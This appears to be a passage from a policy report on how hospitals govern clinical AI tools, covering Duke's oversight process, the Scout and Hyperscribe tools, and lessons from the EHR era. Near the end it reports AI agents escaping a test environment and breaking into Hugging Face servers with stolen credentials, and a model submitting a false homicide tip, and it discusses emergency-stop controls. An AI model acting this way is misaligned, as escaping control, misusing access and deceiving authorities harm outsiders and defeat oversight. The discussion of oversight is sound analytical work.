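Cosgriff, Stone and colleagues (2020), in *The clinical artificial intelligence department*, proposed the most ambitious design. They feared that AI would follow the EHR, which they thought hospitals had adopted mainly for corporate and administrative benefits. They modeled their proposed department on radiology. Arthur Goodspeed and a colleague accidentally made an X-ray image at the University of Pennsylvania in 1890, and after others identified X-rays, Goodspeed began working informally with surgeons there. That collaboration grew into a division and then a department, where clinicians and engineers developed the technology together instead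 of leaving it to outside companies.

A clinical AI department would do research, train specialists, fit models into clinical work and share control of the hospital's data, while the IT department kept the computers running. Its staff would test each model on recent data not used to build it, then run it silently on new patients, then measure its effects in real use. After that, they would regularly check whether its predictions still matched what happened to patients. Cosgriff and colleagues argued that a hospital cannot simply buy a model and switch it on, because models need recalibration.

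The comparison with radiology is imperfect because a radiologist interprets each scan and answers for that reading, while an AI department would not interpret each sepsis alert. Nurses and doctors on the wards would still act on the alerts, so each tool would need an owner who understood their work. The department would also be expensive. Large academic centers could afford one, and some already have something similar, such as Duke AI Health. Healthcare Innovation's *Will Your Health System Hire a Chief AI Officer in 2023?* describes it as drawing on people from across the university.

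For most hospitals, expanding the CMIO role and giving it real powers seems the best way to start. A separate officer makes sense once a health system runs more models than one person can track while also managing the EHR. Bonnie Boles, the CMIO of Tanner Health in Georgia, disagrees. She told Becker's Hospital Review that community hospitals cannot employ teams of AI scientists and would do best with a chief AI officer who deeply understands healthcare. At a small hospital, though, that person may well be the CMIO.

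The chief AI officer title may not last, but whoever takes over the work will need the same powers. The recruiters compared the role to the chief innovation officer, a common post 15 years ago that many health systems later turned into a chief digital officer.

### When one person promotes and polices AI

Hospitals have expected CMIOs to promote software. A recruiter quoted in Health Data Management's *Hiring the Right CMIO for Your Organization* said that successful CMIOs can persuade physicians that a new system is worth the effort. *Identifying the Roles of Healthcare Leaders in HIT Implementation* found seven roles for leaders in technology projects: supporter, change manager, advocate, project manager, decision-maker, facilitator and champion. A decision-maker might stop a project, but the other six mostly help it along, and none of the seven roles is specifically responsible for finding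 out whether the software harms patients.

The new AI posts combine the two jobs more openly. The recruiters said health systems hire a chief AI officer to turn pilot projects into an organization-wide program that includes governance. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a surgeons' white paper, proposes that one officer vet new models, run the existing ones, monitor their performance and phase out the poor ones.

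Suppose a chief AI officer persuades the board to buy a tool that predicts which patients will deteriorate, and part of the officer's bonus depends on how many wards use it. Six months later, nurses complain that most of its alerts are false. The officer decides which figures to collect, how long to wait for improvement and what to tell the board. The officer could sincerely believe that the nurses need more training. The VA's program director, who gave inspectors too low a figure for the unknown queue, may have been just as sincere.

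Separating the two jobs completely would create other problems. The person who runs a tool usually understands it best and can correct it fastest. A reviewer who is blamed for harm but not for delay has little reason to approve anything, much as safety committees have little reason to retire an alert. If only the reviewer can stop a tool, the person running it is no longer fully accountable for its results.

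It seems better for a tool's accountable owner to run it and have the power to turn it off, and for someone else to measure how well it works. *Backcasting the Trust Gap* proposes that the chief AI officer report jointly to the CMO and to the board's quality and safety committee. That would give the board a direct source of information, but the same officer would still certify and audit the models. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, has suggested a "chief observability officer" to monitor AI and assess its value, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The next health system IT C-suite leader*. This officer could report to the board committee while the AI officer reports to an operating executive.

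Both people should be able to pause a tool, and if they disagree about restarting it, an executive senior to both should decide and record why. The AI officer's bonus should not depend on the number of tools in use. AMDIS and WittKieffer found that 78% of CMIOs can earn an annual bonus, so many hospitals would only need to change what the bonus rewards. A small hospital that cannot afford a second officer could ask its quality director to collect the figures, or trade reviews with a neighboring hospital that uses the same tool.

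## How hospitals oversee AI now

A hospital committee often reviews a new AI tool before staff can use it. Hospitals tend to be better at this first review than at monitoring the tool afterwards. Most national guidance on both is voluntary. Duke Health, an academic health system in North Carolina, has one of the best-documented processes. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reports that Duke had governed models since January 2021 and was managing 52. By April 2025, Duke was investing in about 80 AI products.

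### A model's path through Duke's process

Duke requires registration for every algorithm that may affect patient care, including simple scoring rules that clinicians have agreed on, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. For example, doctors and nurses who want a model that predicts which patients on a ward will deteriorate must register it first. The Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight Committee keeps the registry. Its co-chairs are Michael Pencina, the medical school's vice dean for data science, and Eric Poon, the health system's chief health information officer, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*.

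The group then has to consider how much harm the model could do. Poon calls Duke's approach risk-based. Economou, who directs Duke's oversight program, co-wrote *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), which recommends rating a tool by how badly it could injure a patient and how likely that is. The paper also recommends that the team that wants the tool document the risks, and that a separate governance team accept the plan or change it. Duke also has a fast track, presumably for tools with less risk, so a model that could overlook a dying patient would probably not qualify.

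Next, the team tests the model on past patients' records and then runs it silently on current ones. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* lists these as the first two of Duke's four phases. The committee reviews the results and can stop the project. In *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, an article on a university fundraising site, Hujber quotes Economou as saying "we do not move forward" if a tool creates more risk than benefit.

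Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft checklist for the fast track, lists what a team submits for approval. The team reviews the charts of a small, representative group of patients, describes the likely effects of false alarms and missed cases, and prepares training. It also proposes how often to check the tool and which results should lead Duke to update or retire it. The team recommends whether to proceed, and the committee decides. It is sensible to set retirement criteria before launch because staff don't yet depend on the tool.

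After launch, a clinical owner and a model owner are accountable for the tool. At a later checkpoint, the committee reviews a monitoring report on its accuracy, use and effect on care. But the draft checklist does not name the person who must switch the tool off if it meets the retirement criteria, so a weak model could stay in use for years, as Epic's first sepsis model did at Michigan.

### Duke's case for failing fast

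Poon expects some of Duke's tools to fail. *How to Balance AI Adoption with Governance* (Wicklund, 2025) quotes him as saying, "Our governance philosophy is that we need to fail often and fail fast." He argues that a hospital should not demand full proof before anyone tries a tool, since much of the proof has to come from using it. Instead, a clinical team explains why it wants to try the tool and how it will judge the results. It then has to show the committee that the tool helps before using it more widely.

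In October 2024, after a small safety pilot, 160 Duke clinicians began trying two AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note. By January 2025 Duke was offering one of them, Abridge, to 5,000 clinicians, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Duke Health’s Eric Poon, M.D., on Roll-Out of AI-Based Documentation Tool* (2025). Poon said Duke would study the scribe's effect on burnout, satisfaction, retention and productivity. He did not mention counting errors in the notes, though the safety pilot had checked whether the products were ready for clinical use.

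Trying a tool in practice and dropping it quickly if it fails suits an AI scribe better than a model that predicts deterioration. A doctor reads the scribe's draft soon after the visit, can recognize at least some mistakes, and can go back to typing the next day. When a prediction model misses a patient, no alert appears, so nobody notices the mistake unless someone compares the predictions with what happened. Duke first runs the model without showing clinicians its predictions, so it can make that comparison before clinicians rely on the model and its mistakes can harm patients.

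Poon also tells clinicians that they are responsible for anything AI puts in the chart. This is reasonable as a professional duty, but it is a weak safeguard because doctors miss many errors when they review AI drafts.

### Scout and the prompts its users write

Scout is a language model tool that answers questions about one patient's record and links each claim to the note or test result behind it. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation built and runs it. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed Scout's logs from September 2025 to August 2026. In that time, 2,635 people used it for 80,465 tasks, mostly for direct patient care.

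Duke widened access in stages. A randomized trial in seven specialties found that clinicians finished tasks in 37.6% less time with Scout, and their accuracy met the trial's standard for being no worse. A check of 187 claims found none that were invented, but a sample that small could easily miss a problem affecting one claim in 200. Alongside the trial, Duke gave access to 213 clinicians and other staff who had worked with the institute before, and later to several specialties. On July 9, 2026, it opened Scout to 8,306 doctors and other practitioners, who first had to take an 11-minute course. Another 1,768 people started using it within 29 days.

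Under the fail-fast approach, clinicians started using Scout about seven months before the ABCDS committee confirmed its approval on April 27, 2026. These early users were still supervised, because they worked under a research protocol and had given written consent.

Users write their own instructions, or prompts, and can save one for reuse as a "SmartTask". Yeh and colleagues argue against restricting who may write prompts, because restrictions led people to write them in personal documents outside governance. The claim is plausible, since some people hide their use of AI when it is banned. But it appears only in part of one sentence in the paper's discussion, with no count of the documents or the people who kept them, so it is better treated as an observation by the people who run Scout than as a finding of the study.

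Duke lets anyone with access write a prompt but asks for more evidence as more people use it.

| Users of the saved prompt | Evidence required | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| One | The user checks every answer | The user |
| About 1–5 | Over 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least five patients' cases | The local team |
| About 6–20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, including safety, and training material | The local team, with central review |
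| Everyone eligible | Continuing automated checks, with major problems reported | Central governance |

Reviewing prompts more strictly the more widely they are used is a good principle, but the early tests are weak. A prompt tested on only five cases must succeed in all five to exceed 85%, and one that fails for a fifth of patients would still pass about a third of the time. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

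Most of the reuse also fell outside the rules, even though everyone could write prompts. Saved prompts accounted for 15,322 tasks. In another 21,346, users ran the same prompt on more than one patient without saving it as a SmartTask, so the prompt never entered the staged review. Duke logged those tasks, so staff could still look for a faulty prompt afterwards. Of the 752 saved prompts, two had completed approval for the whole health system.

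In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary found that Scout sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. The result looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew how doctors document drugs could spot the error. Duke changed the prompt so Scout copied drug information word for word and did no dose calculations. It later added the same rule to Scout's general instructions, which protected users who had never seen the discharge summary. No faulty summary reached a patient's chart.

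The security review also led Duke to copy Scout's logs into a separate health system archive so others could verify them independently. Independent checks matter here because the institute that built Scout also evaluates it, and its staff wrote the paper. The study covers only the 29 days after the full launch, lacks a complete record of incidents and did not establish whether Scout made patients safer. It is good evidence that a hospital can trace what thousands of users do with a language model, but much weaker evidence about harm.

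### A vendor that retests each version

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes closer testing of a single tool by its vendor, Canvas Medical. The tool, Hyperscribe, turns audio of a visit into structured chart entries, such as a new diagnosis or a drug order, in an EHR that Canvas also makes.

The company tested each version on 823 cases, 736 from real visits and 87 synthetic. Twenty clinicians wrote the scoring criteria, two sets per case. Every version then produced ten notes per case, and software scored them against the criteria. The company requires changes to go through this test before they reach users.

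Staff also collected 107 comments from clinicians between September and December 2025. One reported that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, Hyperscribe recorded them as hers. Because the software logs each stage of its work, engineers could trace the mistake to vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote those instructions and switched to speech recognition that better distinguished speakers. Only two further comments mentioned the problem.

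The median score rose from 84% to about 95% over seven versions, probably mainly because the company moved to newer underlying models, not because of the fixes. The first four versions, which included changes to the prompts and the software's structure, all scored between 83.3% and 84.0%. The fifth, which used the newer models, scored 94.7%. Shah and colleagues also suggest that better models contributed more than the other changes. A quarter of the notes from the last version still scored 80% or less.

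User comments also improved, with the share reporting errors falling from 79% in September to 30% in December. Those percentages could be based on as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The comments came from early adopters, who may be unusually engaged. Users may also report a problem less often once they are used to it.

Shah and colleagues give "cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)" as an example of an issue that needs extended research. This example is more worrying than any of the paper's averages, because even a single case of one patient's information entering another's chart could be dangerous, and a median score would not reveal it.

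The lead author and several co-authors work for Canvas, so the company built the tool, designed the test and reported the result. Hospitals should still want their vendors to run such tests. Computing cost about $3,600 per version, a small expense for a software company. The clinicians' work took 919 hours, nearly half a year of full-time work for one person, but the company can reuse most of it for later versions. A hospital could ask for the results of each retest and compare them with its own tests.

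### What accreditors and coalitions ask for

In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance emphasizes risk-based management, a multidisciplinary governance team, data protection, openness with patients and continuous monitoring, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. Joyce and colleagues add that it counts declining AI performance and near misses as patient safety events. A hospital that follows it would treat a deteriorating model as a safety problem before anyone was injured.

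CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* also recommends more specific measures for decision support, such as how long users take to complete a task.

Hospitals are required to do little of this. One of the few legal duties that fall directly on them is the federal rule against discrimination, which Parker, Economou and Silcox describe in *AI Governance in Health Systems*.

| Expectation | Source | Status |
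|---|---|---|
| Govern and monitor AI, and be open with patients | Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Voluntary |
| Use agreed tests for decision support | CHAI framework | Voluntary |
| Assess and control risks throughout a tool's life | NIST, the federal standards agency | Voluntary |
| Make a "reasonable effort" to find and reduce discrimination by decision support tools | Federal health department rule | Mandatory for hospitals it covers |
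| Meet the FDA's requirements for medical devices | FDA | Mandatory for tools that count as devices |

In 2020 the Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit, and MedStar Health proposed making EHR safety part of hospital accreditation. This would have put more pressure on hospitals than the AI guidance does, because hospitals have to answer accreditation inspectors but can ignore the guidance without consequence.

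Accreditation also has drawbacks. Fear of a Joint Commission citation was one reason staff at Brigham and Women's felt pressure to keep adding alerts. If an AI standard required only a committee and a written policy, hospitals could meet it without monitoring their AI tools. It would be more useful for inspectors to pick three tools from a hospital's inventory and ask for each tool's latest monitoring report and the name of the person who can turn the tool off. Small hospitals could pass this check without an AI department. Large hospitals that have one could still fail if they couldn't produce the reports or name the people responsible.

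### How hospitals report AI incidents

Patients and their families are often the first to notice when care goes wrong, but they usually cannot see that AI was involved. Suppose an AI-drafted reply tells the woman with the swollen calf to wait a week, and she turns out to have another clot. She might complain that her doctor told her to wait. Unless someone checks whether AI drafted the message, the hospital will record the event as the doctor's mistake.

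Joyce and colleagues expect many AI incidents to go unreported or to be blamed on something else. Staff may not know that a tool uses AI, and a vendor's update can change its risks without staff noticing. A tool's repeated mistakes may also go unnoticed if each one looks like an ordinary lapse.

Duke's response was to add an AI flag to its existing safety reports instead of building a separate system. When someone flags a report, the review works as follows:

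1. A clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual safety review, along with the tool's clinical and model owners.
2. The reviewer records the severity, the cause and the potential for harm, including cases in which nobody was hurt.
3. The owners carry out the fix, and staff escalate serious events to the leaders of AI governance as needed.

A separate database holds complaints that don't involve safety events, such as complaints that a tool fits badly into staff's work. Dashboards show leaders the number and severity of incidents, adjusted for comparison across tools and locations.

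A single report form is easier for a busy nurse than two. But the process starts only when someone flags a report, so it misses incidents where no one suspects AI was involved. Reviewers could cover part of that gap by checking the EHR's logs for AI use in every serious incident, flagged or not.

Scout users had been reporting problems through the tool itself, by email or in a chat channel, and as use grew, staff could not sort the reports quickly enough. In May 2026 the institute found a rare fault that could have let Scout answer without evidence. After correcting it, staff built a structured form inside Scout that notifies the technical team immediately.

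Reporting between hospitals is less developed. Joyce and colleagues point to a registry run by the American College of Radiology, which automatically collects results from certain AI tools and shows each participating organization how its tools are performing. The registry can detect a decline sooner than a single hospital could because it has many more cases. They also suggest that policymakers consider legal protection for organizations that share information about incidents. Without it, a hospital's early report of a problem may be used as evidence in a later lawsuit against it.

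### What small hospitals can manage

Duke has statisticians, informatics researchers, lawyers and an innovation institute. In 2024, Parker and colleagues found that AI governance teams at some other health systems had only one to three people. These teams sometimes focused on the developer's own performance figures, privacy, legal issues and whether the software would connect to existing systems. They judged local performance from users' impressions during a pilot or from reviews after launch. Health systems told Parker's team that AI governance could not keep relying on volunteers.

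The cost of running a model is a shrinking part of the problem. Scout's median cost per task fell from $1.35 in February 2026 to $0.09 in September, but staff time has shown no similar decline. If a hospital with 80 tools spent three hours a month checking each one, it would need nearly one and a half full-time staff. With ten tools, the checks would take about nine weeks of one person's time each year, which is still a lot for a rural hospital whose IT manager has other duties.

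*Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025) describes a program that gives technical help to clinics with few resources and lets them learn from each other. The program is part of the Health AI Partnership, which involves Duke. Outside experts can help a clinic choose a tool and set up a test, but someone who works there still has to notice when staff start ignoring the tool.

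A small hospital also has more reason to copy some of Duke's habits than its structure. It can list every AI tool, name an owner for each, and write down before launch what would make the hospital stop using the tool. These steps take a few hours and a manager's backing, and they don't require a data scientist.

### Whether committees watch what they approve

A fair amount of evidence supports the criticism that AI committees approve tools and then stop paying attention. Parker and colleagues found that monitoring often took place mainly during the pilot or just after launch. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a 2024 review of 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI, in which 84% covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after launch. The review looked at written frameworks, so hospitals may do more or less than the documents describe.

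Bryan Health, a hospital system described by Joyce and colleagues, has the same imbalance. Five groups, covering areas such as clinical care, security and law, have each written a 12-question assessment for new tools, for a total of 60 questions before launch. Bryan Health is still defining its criteria for monitoring tools after launch.

*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes a central committee at the University of Wisconsin's health system that sets up a subcommittee for each AI tool. The subcommittee keeps meeting after launch to check the tool's performance. By 2022, the health system had deployed ten tools under this process, retired two and rejected one before use. It had also replaced some models with better versions, which suggests that staff were monitoring how the models performed.

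Liao and colleagues use "retirement" only for tools that worked but were no longer necessary. One retired model predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in another doctor. The hospital later increased its regular staffing and no longer needed the prediction. Neither retirement, then, shows that the committee would withdraw a model because it had become inaccurate. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that the committee may not know about AI inside products that vendors do not market as algorithms.

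Liao and colleagues also give the best reply to the critics, which is that hospitals learn to oversee AI by using it. They doubt they could have justified their committee if several tools had not already needed oversight. Scout's history also supports this, since Duke improved its error reporting after finding a fault in a tool clinicians were already using. A committee that approved nothing until it had a perfect monitoring system would probably never get the staff to build one.

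This explains why oversight often comes late, but it does not excuse launching a risky tool with nobody monitoring it. A hospital can start with a few tools that do little harm when they fail, and add riskier ones as its staff learn. It should not approve tools faster than it adds people to monitor them. It could enforce this by letting approvals expire, as alerts could, unless the tool's owner delivers a monitoring report by a set date. If patients' care depends on the tool, the team would also need a substitute procedure ready before launch, as Joyce and colleagues recommend; otherwise the committee will keep extending the deadline.

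## How far the comparison with AI holds

In 2020, Cosgriff and colleagues asked whether AI would overtake the electronic health record (EHR) as the most disappointing technology in medicine. Several experts have since compared the two, mostly to help hospitals avoid repeating their mistakes with EHRs. The comparison is useful for understanding how an organization loses track of who is responsible for its software. It is less useful for understanding workload, because AI may remove some of the typing that EHRs created. It also needs adapting for companies that build AI, where the people who oversee the technology work for its developer.

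### What experts have argued

In *Déjà Vu?* (2025), Poon, Rosenberg and colleagues give hospitals five lessons from the EHR years: respect the people who use the software, build strong governance, adapt leadership and culture, prepare the workforce, and plan for the long term. Eric Poon, the lead author, co-chairs Duke's AI oversight committee. The paper also names three ways the AI period differs: the regulatory context is different, the workforce has less capacity to absorb new work, and the pace of change is faster.

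Federal payments pushed hospitals to adopt EHRs quickly. Private money has funded the spread of AI instead, including more than $30 billion invested in healthcare AI companies over three years. Hospitals are freer to wait with AI than they were with EHRs, but they are less sure who is in charge. In the US, it is unclear who should set the rules for medical AI, validate the models and pay when they cause harm, according to Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

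The other two differences make each other worse. Packard spent 18 months preparing for a single launch. A hospital that is short of nurses and analysts could not prepare that long for each of dozens of AI tools, and some of the tools would change before it finished.

Rose and Chen (2024), in *Learning from the EHR to implement AI in healthcare*, recommend designing AI around clinicians' work and evaluating it continuously. They also point out that EHRs created the data AI now uses. AI therefore inherits the record's mistakes. If nobody has entered the woman's pregnancy in her chart, a language model reading the chart will miss it just as the drug alert did.

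The American Medical Association (AMA) puts more weight on who designs the tools and who is held responsible for their errors. Its former president Jesse Ehrenfeld said the basic mistake with EHRs was leaving physicians out of their design and rollout, as Robeznieks reports in *In the push for AI in health care, avoid EHR rollout mistakes*. Ehrenfeld had recently seen a surgery resident help an 81-year-old patient lean over her gurney to sign a consent form on a computer cart, when a signature pad would have been easier. But involving physicians is not enough, since doctors at Brigham and Women's requested many of the pop-ups that their colleagues later ignored.

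The AMA also wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to know a tool's risks and reduce them, such as its developer or an organization that requires doctors to use it. This position suits the doctors the AMA represents, but it is still a sensible rule. It will sometimes make the doctor liable, because the doctor may be the only person who knows that the patient had a clot last year.

All of this is expert judgment based on experience and earlier research. None of the papers compared hospitals that applied the lessons to AI with hospitals that did not, so some of the lessons may make little difference.

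### Four technical differences

An EHR's rules give the same result every time, so an order that triggers an alert about warfarin and an antibiotic today will trigger it again tomorrow unless someone changes the settings. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so it can draft two different replies to the same message. This makes faults even harder to find before launch. Suppose one in every 20 of a tool's drafts fails to warn the woman with the swollen calf about another clot. A hospital that tests her message once has a 95% chance of seeing a good draft, and it would have to run the message 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. After launch, staff who report a bad draft may be unable to reproduce it, so the hospital needs a log of what the tool wrote.

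Not all AI varies in this way. The Epic sepsis model gives the same score whenever it receives the same data. Software can also catch some of a language model's errors automatically. Shah and colleagues found that 6.6% of attempts to write a note with Hyperscribe, the tool that turns visits into chart entries, ran into at least one error, usually because the model's answer was in the wrong format. The software retried and eventually completed 99.6% of the notes. But a format check has the same limit as a barcode scan, since a false statement in the right format will pass.

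Suppliers can also change a model after a hospital has approved it. Many hospitals kept the old version of the sepsis model for years, but when a model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can replace it for every customer at once. Hospitals are then less likely to be stuck with an outdated model and more likely to be using one that nobody there has tested. The new model will often be better on average, as it was for Hyperscribe, but it can still make new errors that the average doesn't show. A hospital should therefore approve a particular version and treat a new one as unapproved until someone has retested it.

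Nurses could work around the hospital's EHR but could not bring their own, whereas they can use a chatbot on their own phones at work. This makes workarounds harder to see. It also removes a safeguard that mattered at Packard, a unit head's ability to postpone a tool's launch, because staff can adopt chatbots one by one without a launch. Similarly, an accountable owner can turn off only the tools that the hospital supplies.

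The most consequential difference is that AI agents can act without waiting for a person's approval. In an ordinary EHR, a drug order does nothing until a clinician signs it. *Integrating systems thinking and implementation science in biomedical informatics research* describes a hospital that turned on its EHR's ambient listening features, which record and interpret what people say, and was considering using them to write physicians' orders. This would raise the same problem as AI-drafted messages if a doctor still signed each order, but a different one if orders took effect without a signature.

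Suppose an agent manages the woman's warfarin. It reads her latest blood test, changes the dose and sends the order to the pharmacy. The pharmacist is now the first person who could notice a mistake. The doctor's signature was a weak check, but removing it would let more errors through unless the agent made fewer.

A good way to limit this danger is to restrict what the software can do, as some hospitals already have with spinal vincristine. Hyperscribe can similarly produce only a fixed set of chart actions. A hospital could let the agent adjust a warfarin dose by up to 10% and require a doctor's signature for any larger change. The hospital should measure that change from the last dose the patient safely took. UCSF's 5% rule instead measured from a calculated dose, which may itself be wrong.

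### The case that the comparison misleads

Executives and the federal government pushed EHRs onto clinicians, whereas many clinicians are bringing in AI themselves. An opinion article in the trade magazine Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) predicts that more than 80% of Canadian physicians will be using generative AI by the end of 2027. It argues that months of design followed by a fixed launch date belonged to the EHR era, and that hospitals add to the risk by using the same process for AI, because exhausted clinicians will not wait. On this view, hospitals need to learn to govern tools their staff already use, and people who remember the EHR will wrongly prepare for resistance.

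This argument is strongest on documentation. EHRs made doctors spend their evenings typing, and an AI scribe does much of that typing for them. If a hospital delays scribes because it fears repeating the EHR rollout, it prolongs one of the worst effects of EHRs. Ehrenfeld said EHRs had been the leading cause of physician dissatisfaction until insurers' approval requirements overtook them.

The evidence on scribes is encouraging but uneven. *From patient notes to prognostication*, a review of AI in orthopedics, reports that such tools have improved the time doctors spend on notes, the length of visits, doctors' satisfaction and measures of burnout. The Canadian article claims that scribes and AI decision support together save 5 to 15 hours a week, or one to three hours every working day. An opinion article is weak support for so large a saving, especially when UC San Diego found no significant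 time saved on replies to patients.

Much less is known about whether the notes are right. Shah and colleagues, who make a competing kind of tool, say that research on scribes has focused more on efficiency and clinicians' experience than on the quality of the notes. They cite a plan by Afshar and colleagues for monitoring ambient AI in a trial of 20 providers and more than 8,500 visits. That many visits would be enough to find fairly rare errors if someone checked the notes against recordings. Twenty providers are too few to learn much about burnout, which varies a great deal from person to person. The most useful trial would randomly assign clinicians to work with or without a scribe, include the work they do at home, and count serious errors in both groups' notes, since tired doctors who type their own notes make mistakes too.

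The critics are probably right about workload. A hospital that has tested an AI scribe for serious errors has little reason to delay it just because EHRs gave doctors more work in the evenings. The critics' argument is weaker on accountability, because the scribe saves doctors time but someone else has to test new versions and investigate incidents. That is often an informatics team of two or three people, and a popular tool can give them more work than an unpopular one.

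Clinicians also don't choose every AI tool they depend on. In the ambient listening example, the hospital turned the features on across the whole organization shortly after they became available. In operating rooms, the software predicts when the surgery will end, and anesthesia staff use the prediction to plan when to wake the patient. Those staff may have had no say in adopting the software, and the patient certainly had none.

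### When the developer employs the overseers

A hospital that buys AI has different interests from the company that sells it, which gives the hospital some reason to look for faults. At a company that builds AI, the people who look for dangerous behavior and the people who sell the model have the same employer. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how difficult this arrangement can be.

In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The agents were trying to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and gave it and another group, Redwood Research, six days of access to investigate. On September 12, OpenAI's chief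 executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators broader access.

About two weeks later, the company dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The three gave their side in posts on X and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

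| | Reason the employee says OpenAI gave | The employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details first, kept his managers informed, and never shared company secrets |

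OpenAI gave a quite different account, saying that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). An internal memo read, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also said it agreed with the three employees' recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. It did not disclose the specific violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

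Nobody outside the company can tell from this who is right. The employees' replies are detailed, but they are defending their reputations. OpenAI has given few details, though employers often have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal. It also has secrets worth protecting. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which an attacker could use. Both sides could be partly right if the three employees acted in good faith but the company's written rules differed from its everyday practice.

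Whoever is right in the dispute, the oversight arrangement had a weakness, because OpenAI wrote the rules on what its overseers could share, investigated whether they had broken them, and decided the penalty. The VA's program office had no such power over the inspectors who examined its record system.

The law does not fill this gap. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, said that California protects employees who report to the government, the police or their own company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thinks it probably shouldn't protect the second group (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). This is reasonable, since a right to give confidential material to any group that calls itself a safety organization would be easy to abuse. But the lack of protection leaves AI companies largely in control of what outsiders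 learn. EHR contracts similarly barred hospital staff from sharing screenshots until Congress acted.

Several lessons from hospitals seem to transfer. A developer should decide before an incident what its staff may tell an outside evaluator, and name someone who can answer questions the same day. The three employees asked for clear rules like these. Evaluators should be able to read the logs themselves, so that an investigation does not depend on how much one employee dares to say. Before a company dismisses someone who works with evaluators, a board committee could review the evidence in confidence. The company could still make a justified dismissal, and the remaining staff would have a reason to believe it was justified.

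Other lessons transfer poorly. A hospital can test a model on its own patients, but a developer cannot test every use its customers will find. The patients a hospital's software may harm are owed a duty by the hospital and know where to complain. AI agents can also harm outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had not asked OpenAI's agents to do anything for it. Nolan reports that by October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organizations to misbehavior by its agents. Some of them may not have known that anything had happened, so an incident system that relies on complaints would have missed them.

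### Nadella's emergency brake

On October 10, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should assume any advanced model they use could be compromised. An authorized person, he wrote, should always be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task". Constantin (2026) summarizes his reasoning in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*: engineers could trace a fault in older software to a particular piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's behavior to its training in the same way. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions.

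Nadella compares a model to a powerful employee, who might be honest but could still make a mistake or come under someone else's control. Companies already limit what such employees can reach and record what they do. He wants to apply the same controls to AI from outside the model, and to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". No model should check its own work, and every important action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter. The customer remains responsible, whatever assurances the supplier gives.

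Recent incidents support Nadella's caution. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI* (2026) mentions an Anthropic model that submitted a false tip in a homicide case. Microsoft also stands to profit from the idea. Nine days after the post, it was promoting controls for rogue agents, according to Riley's *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (2026). This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at Microsoft's products, but it is a weak argument against being able to stop a model.

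The hospital cases suggest that a brake is harder to build than it sounds, because stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself be dangerous. If the warfarin agent has canceled the old order but not yet placed the new one, pausing it leaves the woman with no blood thinner, so the brake has to restore the old order and tell her nurse. Ehrenfeld made a related point about an algorithm running a patient's ventilator during surgery. He would need to know, "How do I hit the 'off' switch?" The ventilator would also need to keep working after he turned the algorithm off.

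The person authorized to stop an AI agent must also be present where it is used. In Pittsburgh, the doctors who saw the delays could not stop the system. A hospital could let any nurse or doctor pause an agent for their own patient, and let the accountable owner stop it everywhere. Some of those pauses would be unnecessary, but they would do little harm, because each would affect only one patient and staff would return to the ordinary procedure.

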